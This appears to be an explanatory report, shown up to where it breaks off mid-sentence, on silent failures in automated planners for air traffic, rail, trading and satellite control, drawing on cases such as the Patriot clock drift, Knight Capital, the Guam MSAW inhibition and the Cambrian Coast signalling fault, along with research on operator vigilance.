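# Detecting silent failures in automated planners used for time-critical control

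## Predictive planners in control rooms and what a silent failure is

A predictive planner is software that forecasts how a controlled system will behave over the next minutes or hours, then proposes or carries out a course of action. Air traffic centres use such software to find aircraft on converging paths. Grid control rooms use it to check whether the network would survive the loss of a line, and railway control centres use it to decide which of two trains should cross a junction first. In each case a person is still responsible for the result, and engineers call these air traffic controllers, grid dispatchers and railway signallers operators.

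Much of this work is time-critical, meaning that an uncorrected error can cause harm within seconds to tens of minutes. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close the gap between them by 15 nautical miles every minute. Software that extrapolates every pair of tracks at once helps a controller with twenty aircraft on the screen. It becomes dangerous when it stops or goes wrong and the screen looks the same as it does when there are no conflicts.

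### Six stages, from sensor to person

A planner is easier to understand, and its failures are easier to place, as a chain of six stages:

1. Data intake: radar returns, weather reports, timetables and flight plans arrive from outside.
2. State estimate: the software combines them into a picture of the system as it is now.
3. Prediction: it carries that picture forward in time. The distance forward is the look-ahead time.
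4. Choice of plan: it selects, ranks or tests possible responses.
5. Alert or display: it turns the result into a flashing label, a sound or a line in a list.
6. Delivery: the label, sound or line reaches a person who can do something about it.

Conflict Alert, a warning function in American air traffic control, doesn't choose a plan, so the rest of the chain is easy to follow. The software uses radar data to estimate each aircraft's position, speed and heading. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reduces the prediction to a few steps. Designers set a required safety distance D and a look-ahead time T that gives people at least enough time to deal with most dangerous situations. The program projects each aircraft's position up to time T, calculates the distance between the aircraft at each projected point, and raises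 an alert if any distance is D or less.

The look-ahead time T is about two to three minutes in high-altitude airspace, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The study defines a conflict as two aircraft coming within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same moment. Near airports, where aircraft fly much closer together, T is 40 seconds, according to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*. When the alert fires, the labels beside the two aircraft flash on the radar screen and an entry appears in a list, and the controller decides what to do.

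Conflict Alert does not account for where a pilot intends to go. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft approaching the same point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The alert fires because the extrapolated paths lead to a loss of separation, which the turn then prevents.

Conflict Probe, a companion tool, can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead because it uses the filed flight plan and cleared route changes as well as speed and heading. A red number beside an aircraft shows how many losses of separation the tool predicts, and a yellow number shows how many times only the safety margins around two aircraft's expected paths would overlap. Controllers can also test a route change for new conflicts before they issue the instruction, so the tool helps them choose a plan.

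The probe's weak point in 2012 was where its warnings appeared. Two controllers often share a sector, one at the main radar display and one at a second screen for flight data. The warnings appeared only on the second screen, and Rein and colleagues noted that a controller working alone in heavy traffic would rarely or never look at it. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, tested this with eight controllers over 12 simulated sessions. The controllers used the probe only when its warnings appeared on the main radar display, and there it improved their performance.

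### SMART and its rollout in 2026

Conflict Alert and Conflict Probe help the controllers of one sector. The FAA's newest planner, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), covers traffic across the whole country and works much further ahead. Air Space Intelligence, which earlier built software for airline dispatchers, is supplying it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), presents SMART as one part of a new flow management system for the agency's national command centre.

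SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. It forecasts where traffic will exceed airspace capacity and recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the congestion. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that the software uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI. It plans hours, days or weeks ahead, and according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, its purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, with no claim to improve safety.

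Specialists at a single centre near Washington, open around the clock, review the software's output. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), they send recommendations to the command centre, which relays them to air traffic facilities across the country, and the local facility can reject a change. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside the existing ones.

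The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three main airports, and on 10 November extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. It credited the Washington trial with rerouting 180 flights and saving each an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures measure benefit but not how often a forecast was wrong or absent, which is the information needed to assess silent failure. House Democrats, who had asked in October for an audit of the software, objected in a letter that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation.

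At a hearing on 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said the tool runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford was asked for the benchmarks that would show whether SMART was ready to expand and named none. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that aviation unions were giving a different account of whether controllers' work had changed.

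On 13 November, three days after the national rollout, a ground stop, an order that holds departing flights on the ground, disrupted air travel across the country. Ortutay and Funk report that the Homeland Security secretary saw no indication of a link to SMART, that the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA repeated this the next day, and that Air Space Intelligence denied any part in it. Those were early statements, and some came from bodies with a stake in the system. Still, the cause officials gave was a communications fault, which could disrupt flights without a planning tool being involved.

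### Advice, veto and acting alone

How much harm a failed planner can do depends on how much of the job it does. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes a ten-level scale of decision automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto.

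A planner can advise (levels 2 to 5), act unless vetoed (level 6) or act alone (levels 7 to 10). SMART advises. Conflict Alert gives no advice and leaves the whole decision to the controller. A planner at level 6 might send an aircraft a new altitude after 30 seconds unless the controller pressed a key. Automatic route setting on British main lines acts alone, working through the timetable and setting points and signals for ordinary trains while a signaller watches.

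Levels 7 to 10 differ in what the computer reports to the operator after it acts. At level 7 it must report every action. At level 8 it reports only when asked, at level 9 only when its own rules call for a report, and at level 10 never. An operator can therefore treat a missing report as a warning sign at level 7, but not at level 10, where the computer normally reports nothing.

A planner fully replaces the operator only if it acts alone, and then only for that task. A planner that acts unless vetoed also replaces the operator in effect if the time allowed for a veto is shorter than a person needs to understand the proposal. Advice can also be mandatory. The collision-avoidance system in airliner cockpits tells pilots to climb or descend, and Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that procedures require pilots to obey it in some circumstances.

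The scale also leaves out everything that comes before the decision. The National Research Council therefore treats gathering and processing information as a separate dimension, and a planner's overall degree of automation includes both dimensions as well as carrying out the action. Conflict Alert is at the bottom of the decision scale but does much of the gathering and processing. People need help with this work, and the council lists extrapolating complex trajectories among controllers' known weaknesses. The same list includes noticing unexpected, infrequent events, such as the failure of a reliable planner. The council recommended low levels of decision automation for tasks with uncertain and risky consequences. It argued that handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable enough for a machine, but that an automatic instruction to a pilot is less predictable because the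 pilot may be unable to comply or may misread it.

### Silent and announced failures

A failure is silent when a planner or its alarms stop working, or give wrong output, and the operator gets no signal that something has broken, such as an error message, a blank screen or a call from the maintenance desk. If the operator does get such a signal, the failure is announced. Even if technicians have known about a fault for an hour, the failure is silent if none of them has told the operator.

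In some silent failures the output stops, as when alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working before the North American blackout of August 2003, and in others it continues but is wrong. At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, so 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. He used the story to argue for SMART, whose forecasts could have helped planners route around the storm, but any forecasting tool, including SMART, can fall behind the weather in the same way.

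A silent failure can also occur when the software is working correctly. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation which found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Diagnostic checks on the program would not find a fault like that, because it affects only the delivery of the warning.

An outage on 21 September 2026, the day SMART went into service, included both an obvious failure and a silent one, though in telecommunications lines and not in a planner. A circuit blew at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, and when officials tried to switch to the backup line, they found that an Amtrak construction crew had cut it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA then paused flights in the Northeast. People noticed the blown circuit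 because they were using it, but on this account they didn't learn that the backup had been cut until they needed it.

### The four outcomes of an alert

An alert can appear or not, whether or not the problem it is meant to catch exists. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, has a name for each of these four combinations. For Conflict Alert, a real problem means that two aircraft will lose separation unless somebody acts.

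| | Alert appears | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | Hit | Miss |
| No real problem | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Timing can make it hard to classify an alert as a success or a failure. If an aircraft on approach to one of two parallel runways suddenly turns towards an aircraft approaching the other, the alert may fire at once and still come too late to prevent the loss of separation. Allendoerfer and colleagues classify this as a hit, but late. The opposite case is a false alert about an aircraft that was about to turn away anyway, which a few more seconds of waiting would have avoided. A longer look-ahead time gives fewer late hits but more premature alarms.

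Conflict Probe's score depends heavily on the measure used. FAA analysts replayed recorded traffic from the Washington en route centre and shifted flights in time to create conflicts, because controllers prevent most conflicts in real traffic. About 17,000 pairs of aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The probe missed almost no conflicts outright, so the analysts counted late warnings as misses. Rein and colleagues calculated that, before the improvements under test, the probe at its best caught about 92 per cent of conflicts and raised a false alarm on about 8 per cent of the harmless pairs. Only about one alert in ten was correct, because harmless pairs greatly outnumbered conflicts.

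They also calculated the share of the probe's judgments that were correct. It was again about 92 per cent when they counted every correct rejection, but about 10 per cent when they left correct rejections out. The choice matters because many of those rejections concerned aircraft so far apart that no controller would have considered them, and software can score highly by not raising alerts about such aircraft.

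### Why silence is ambiguous

When an operator sees no alert, there may be nothing wrong, a working system may have missed a problem, or the system may have failed and be unable to show any alerts. A failed system misses every problem, but it also raises no false alarms, so its silence is correct whenever nothing is wrong, which is most of the day.

How much an operator can infer from silence depends on how often the alarm normally sounds. Suppose that a working alarm goes off at random moments, r times an hour on average. The chance that it stays quiet for t hours is then e^(−rt). If p is the probability that the alarm was already dead when the quiet spell began, the probability after t quiet hours is

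p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rt)).

If the prior probability p that an alarm has failed is 1 in 10,000, one quiet hour raises it to about 69 per cent for an alarm that normally sounds ten times an hour. For an alarm that sounds once a month, the probability stays at almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Real alarms are harder to interpret because traffic thins out at night, when an experienced controller may expect a quiet hour. Controllers have good reason to dislike nuisance alerts, but these alerts are also evidence that the system is working, and a designer who removes them removes that evidence.

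Even an alarm that sounds often can stop working without anyone noticing. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities and estimated that between 81 and 87 per cent were unnecessary or a nuisance. In 67 per cent of the cases where controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the alert. Controllers who usually act before an alert have little reason to wonder why one did not sound.

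Human review of a planner's output, the main safeguard around SMART, has a similar gap. A specialist can reject a poor reroute shown on the screen, but if the software overlooks a bottleneck, it produces no recommendation to review.

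## Where a planner can fail without raising an alarm

A planner's error checks cover the faults its designers foresaw, such as a dropped connection or a number outside the permitted range. Silent failures get past these checks because the faulty stage's output looks valid, so later stages process it as usual. The fault and the missing warning can also occur at different stages. Bad data may cause a wrong forecast while the only message about the data sits in an inbox that nobody reads. An analysis of each stage therefore has to explain both how its output goes wrong and why the operator gets no warning.

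Official investigations cover the six stages unevenly. The best-documented cases come from air defence, share trading, rail signalling, satellite operations and air traffic control. Not all of the systems were planners in the full sense, but they are still useful evidence because each took in data, processed it automatically and depended on people to notice a problem.

### Data intake: old data that looks current

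When an outside source goes down, the connection usually drops and the software can report the loss. It is worse for the operator if the source keeps sending old values, or if the intake software repeats the last value it received, because those values have the right format and fall in a plausible range. Only their age is wrong. Software can check age if every value carries its time of measurement and someone has set a maximum age. The check fails if a computer along the way stamps each message with the time it forwarded it, because an hour-old reading then looks new.

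When two airliners are flying towards each other at 450 knots each, a display that is only 20 seconds behind shows them five nautical miles farther apart than they are, which is the full horizontal separation standard at high altitude. If the delay affects every aircraft equally, the traffic on the screen still looks normal.

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost nearly $7.5 million to stale data in October 2011. It had used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and when trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the episode in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The quoting software had no fault to report, since it was calculating quotes from the data it had. A comparison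 with live prices would have exposed the error, but the SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

Knight then limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade went through, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The SEC criticised these fixes as too narrow because they guarded only against a repeat of the same mistake and did not address other sources of bad orders. Ten months later Knight had a far larger failure at another stage.

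### State estimate: the Patriot clock at Dhahran

Estimating the current state from incoming data requires an accurate clock. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery assigned to protect the air base there was switched on but did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock arithmetic.

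When the Patriot's radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar system then processed only the returns from that area, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud, and the system discarded anything outside it. A small error in time therefore moved the gate away from the missile, in four steps:

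1. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000.
2. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth repeats forever, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. Autarkaw, in *Round off errors and the Patriot missile*, gives the stored value as 209715/2097152, which is too small by about 0.000000095.
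3. That is an error of one part in 2^20, or about one in a million, so the calculated time fell steadily behind. After 100 hours the gap was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or 0.3433 seconds.
4. Multiplying the time error by the missile's speed gives the distance by which the gate was misplaced, which GAO put at 687 metres.

GAO calculated the error for several running times:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
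|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli forces had measured a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. GAO's figures give a shift of 55 metres at that point, so the gate was about 275 metres deep. A missile that should have been in the centre of the gate reached its edge after about 20 hours, and after 100 hours it was two and a half gate-depths from the centre. GAO's distances assume a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours is about 575 metres, which still puts the missile far outside the gate.

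The slow clock alone does not explain the miss, though, because the prediction depends on the time between two detections, and the errors nearly cancel if both readings are slow by almost the same amount. For detections ten seconds apart, the remaining error would be about ten millionths of a second, in which a Scud travels two centimetres. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the errors did not cancel. Programmers had written a more accurate time conversion, but they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. After this partial update, the program subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.3433-second error in the result.

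The fault raised no alarm because an empty range gate was an ordinary result, which the crew would also have seen if the first detection had been a stray echo. The gate became less accurate the longer the battery ran without interruption, and most crews would take a long uninterrupted run as a sign that the system was healthy.

### Prediction: assumptions that stop holding

Prediction relies on a model of the system, and every model leaves something out. Conflict Alert assumes that aircraft will keep flying straight. A power-flow forecast assumes that the network has the lines listed in its database, an assumption that failed before the 2003 blackout, when software monitoring the Midwestern grid used an obsolete model. When an assumption stops holding, the software runs the same calculation and gives an answer that looks just as precise. Software can check for missing or out-of-range inputs,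 but an assumption is usually not an input. In planners that learn from past data, it may not even be written down, because it is implicit in the choice of training examples.

The Patriot is also the best official case of a broken assumption. Its designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews kept batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against missiles flying more than twice as fast. The shift of the range gate grows with both target speed and running time. At GAO's drift rate, the shift for a 1,500-mile-per-hour target after four hours is about nine metres, which is too small to matter.

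The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying how many hours that meant. GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would become ineffective, although this took only a simple extrapolation from a 20 per cent shift after eight hours to a 50 per cent shift after 20. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

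Until then, crews could have reset the clock to zero by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. But they had no reason to do so every few hours, and no record of their own system's drift. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against attaching external ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach recorders, and the data revealed the shift.

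### Choice of plan: valid steps, bad result

At the fourth stage, the software searches for a plan that meets its constraints and scores best on some measure, such as total delay. It reports an error if no plan meets the constraints. A plan that meets them all but is bad for some other reason produces no error, because the software does not measure what is wrong with it.

Suppose a railway planner minimises total delay while keeping trains safely apart. It may hold one train outside a junction for 40 minutes because this saves two minutes for each of 30 others. The plan breaks none of the planner's rules and has the best score. But if the waiting train's driver is about to reach the legal limit on working hours, and nobody has given the software that limit, the plan will leave the train on the main line without a driver. The signaller sees a normal plan and can reject it only if they know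 about the driver's hours.

The closest case in the official record is Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012, although it was caused by a faulty software installation, not a poor choice between options. Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders (parent orders) and split each into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. For a new trading programme, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a routine called Power Peg. Technicians were supposed to replace the old code on eight servers, but one technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work.

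Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, two years after Knight stopped using the routine, it moved the function that counted the shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the flag switched the routine back on, the eighth server kept sending child orders without limit. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million.

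The total was wrong, which no test of a single child order would have caught. Knight had a limit on order prices, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, and a price check cannot detect that a customer's order has already been filled. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

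### Alerts switched off at Guam

Even if every earlier stage works, a setting can prevent the alert. On 6 August 1997 Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into high ground while approaching Guam International Airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. Guam's radar computer ran a program called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is below a safe minimum altitude for its position, but the program raised no alert.

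The National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes how FAA staff switched off the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) for almost all of Guam's airspace. In March 1993, to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts, staff prepared settings that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covers less than 4 per cent of the area inside its outer edge, and none of it is near the runway. Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed on the change as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995.

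There were two chances to catch the problem. In July 1995 an evaluation of the facility recorded that the warning was operating but inhibited. The evaluators also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators could not find one. In 1996 technicians preparing a new version of the software copied the ring into it. By the time of the crash, the temporary measure had been in place for two and a half years.

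The change was meant to quiet the warning, and a check that the program was running would have passed throughout. After the crash, the FAA restored the warning with adjusted settings, and it still averaged 18 nuisance alerts a day. If alerts came randomly at that rate, a working system would go a whole day without one about once in 66 million days. Controllers used to 18 alerts a day would have noticed the silence, but those who had worked without alerts since 1995 had nothing to compare it with.

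It is uncertain how much difference the alert would have made. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to cross-check it. In a simulation after the crash, the unrestricted program raised an alert about 64 seconds before impact. In that time, a controller would have had to notice it and tell the crew, and the crew would have had to climb. Still, the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) records the NTSB's conclusions that the inhibition contributed to the accident and that the agency's quality assurance for the warning was inadequate.

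The FAA then rechecked the warning at all 193 sites that had it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, the settings did not match a recently installed radar. The agency also flew its own aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the alert fired, and found an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that nobody had known about. Until then, inspections of new radars did not have to include the altitude warning.

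### A display that stopped updating on the Cambrian Coast line

At Guam the alert was missing, whereas on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales a display indicated that all was well, and signallers' instructions required them to check that display. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British railway accidents, reconstructed the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

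The line has no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. Both appear on a screen in the driver's cab, and equipment on the train enforces the speed limit. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to protect level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October a train asked for a stretch of track it had already given up, and the radio block centre restarted itself. This was a deliberate safe response to a conflict, and it was happening 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary restrictions, because the centre held them in memory that did not survive a restart. A second computer, the GEST server, kept a copy. The procedure for getting back to normal was as follows:

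1. The GEST server sends its copy of the restrictions to the radio block centre.
2. The radio block centre reports back which restrictions it now holds.
3. The server compares this report with what the signallers originally entered, and marks each restriction on their screen with a green flag if the two agree and a red flag if they don't.
4. The signallers compare the flags with a printed list and click a button that allows trains to run again.

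The Operation thread, a component of the server's software, did the work in steps 1 and 3. It had stopped, probably because it had read a corrupted entry in the server's database. The radio block centre therefore received no restrictions. The signallers' screen was designed to change only when the thread sent it a change, so it went on showing the green flags from before the restart. The server should have disabled the button during any mismatch, but in this condition it enabled the button. The signallers compared the flags with their list, found that they matched and reopened the line.

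Two other threads ran automatic checks on either side of the stopped thread, exchanging messages with the screen and the radio block centre every half second. They would have raised an alarm if either link had failed, but both links were working. The server briefly displayed the error message "unknown exception" on a terminal in an equipment room where no staff normally worked. RAIB thought signallers and technicians were unlikely to have understood the message, since neither their training nor the manual mentioned it.

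The signallers' screen showed a clue. After a normal restart, the flags turned red, disappeared and came back one by one in green, but with the thread stopped they all came back at once. Nobody had asked signallers to watch the flags return, and the procedure did not include trying to enter a new restriction, which would have produced an error.

Trains started at 07:17 the next morning, and three crossed the affected section without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the information on the cab display, and a technician then discovered that the system was not sending temporary restrictions to any train. The failure had gone unnoticed for almost 11 hours. Drivers receive a weekly notice of restrictions and should report any that are missing from the display,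 but RAIB observed that reliance on the display may override their memory of the notice.

The signallers' check failed because of a gap in the design. European standards required the highest of four safety levels for speed information, equivalent to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST server met only the second level, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That works only if the screen gets its information by a different route from the one that loads the restrictions. Instead, the signallers were in effect checking the Operation thread's work against its own last report. None of the specifications required separate routes, and RAIB concluded that the team in Spain that developed the software was probably unaware of the need for them.

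Some uncertainty remains about the original fault because, while restoring service, staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs that would have shown whether the data was corrupt. Ansaldo's engineers later reproduced what the signallers had seen by stopping the thread on a replica system, and they found no other failure that had the same effect. After the incident, control centre staff began checking reloaded restrictions against a separate data logger, and maintenance staff began verifying every day that trains were receiving them. Simon French, the chief inspector at RAIB, said that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

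### Warnings that reached nobody

Knight Capital had a warning of the fault of 1 August 2012 well before it cost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that included the order router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and that employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

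After the opening the failure was no longer silent, since senior staff could see enormous positions building up in one account, but they could not see why. The account held trades from several sources, and the firm's main monitoring tool displayed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts and ran late when trading was heavy. Nobody used the emails, which pointed to the right cause. Engineers instead guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

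A paging fault caused a similar gap in satellite operations in 2019. The US Air Force had warned that Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), might collide with SpaceX's Starlink 44 on 2 September. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* quotes SpaceX's account of what followed. The two teams last exchanged emails on 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and agreed that neither needed to act. Later updates raised it to 1.69 in 1,000, above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 for moving a satellite, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages about the increase.

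The collision risk passed ESA's threshold on the evening of 29 August, according to the EU diplomatic service's account, *SOS SOS SOS* (2019), and on the morning of 2 September ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters to raise its orbit. Nothing was damaged, and with days to act the case was not time-critical. The extra time did not help the Starlink operator, who did not know there was a message to look for. ESA planned its manoeuvre using an answer, by then five days old, that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said in ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019) that negotiating by email would not be viable as the number of satellites grew.

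In both cases the sending computer had worked correctly, and a log of sent messages would have looked complete. Only a reply from the recipient could have shown that somebody had read them.

### What would reveal a failure at each stage

At every stage the operator sees something that looks normal, so exposing the failure takes information that does not come from the faulty part.

| Stage | Symptom of a silent failure | Observation that would reveal it |
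|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Values are plausible but old | The time of measurement, or the same quantity from another source |
| State estimate | The picture is plausible but drifts away from reality | An outside clock, or an object whose position is already known |
| Prediction | Forecasts look normal under conditions the designers did not expect | Running time, speed and other conditions compared with the design limits; forecasts compared with what happened |
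| Choice of plan | Each step is valid but the overall result is bad | Totals going out compared with totals coming in, or a constraint that only the operator knows |
| Alert | The program is running and no alerts appear | A test that ought to trigger an alert, such as a low flight by an inspection aircraft |
| Display | The screen shows the expected state and has stopped updating | A reading from the controlled system by a separate route, such as a data logger or a test train |
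| Delivery | The warning exists in a log, an inbox or a paging queue | An acknowledgement from a named person |

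## How reduced workload changes what operators notice

Some silent failures leave a clue on a screen that people are watching. On the Cambrian Coast line, for example, the green flags came back all at once instead of one by one. Whether anyone notices such a clue depends on where their attention is, and a planner shifts their attention by taking over part of the job.

Taking work away from an operator has two opposite effects. A controller who no longer has to project every pair of tracks has time to compare the software's output with the radar picture. But they also have less reason to look at those tracks, because the software is nearly always right, and they are less able to judge its output, because they no longer work out their own answer. Their awareness and manual skill also fade, which matters most when they have to take over.

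Psychologists divide the mistakes people make when relying on automation into errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. A planner that stops leads mainly to errors of omission, while one that keeps producing plausible but wrong plans leads to both kinds.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators on long patrols missed echoes they should have seen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about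 a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that people get worse at watching tasks because watching draws on a limited supply of attention and gives them no chance to restore it. For decades the usual explanation had been that dull tasks leave people under-stimulated. But people who have just finished a watching task rate it as demanding and report more stress than before it, and blood flow in the brain falls as their detection gets worse. Other psychologists put more weight on wandering thoughts, and the dispute continues. Either way, a shift spent supervising a planner may look like light duty on a roster without being restful.

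*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review of attempts to model and predict lapses in controllers' vigilance, lists reduced alertness in quiet periods, poorer processing when workload spikes, and slower responses when automation handles routine tasks. Controllers sit still and watch screens through shifts that regularly exceed six hours, and sometimes neither they nor their supervisors notice that performance has dropped.

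Mackworth's volunteers had 24 signals an hour to look for. A planner may fail once in several years, and people overlook rare things more often than common ones, even when looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Unlike those participants, an operator who is busy with traffic may not be searching for planner faults at all.

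### How much checking is enough

It makes sense to check a machine less often as it proves itself. Complacency means checking less than the machine's actual reliability warrants, so the word has a clear meaning only if we can say how much checking is warranted. A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that:

- each check takes c hours of the operator's time;
- failures occur at random, λ per hour on average;
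- every hour that a failure goes undetected does as much harm as losing k hours of the operator's time.

If the operator checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A failure lasts T/2 hours on average before a check finds it, which costs λkT/2 per hour. The sum of the two is smallest when

T = √(2c/(λk)).

If a check takes five seconds, the planner fails once in 1,000 hours and k = 100, the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If engineers make the planner 100 times more reliable, the best interval grows to 100 minutes, and the average failure goes undetected for 50 minutes. In time-critical control, the harm would be done long before then. The model is crude because it assumes that harm builds up steadily, whereas two aircraft on a collision course meet at a particular moment. But it shows why even a diligent operator who checks a very reliable planner at the best interval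 will still find most failures too late.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection to how researchers used the word "complacency". An operator who divides their time perfectly among several tasks will still be looking elsewhere when some failures happen, so missing a failure doesn't prove they were checking too little.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which brought complacency into the laboratory, partly answers that objection because it compared people who had the same tasks and differed only in how the automation behaved. In two experiments, 40 participants used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel supply while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine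 missed some malfunctions without warning, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

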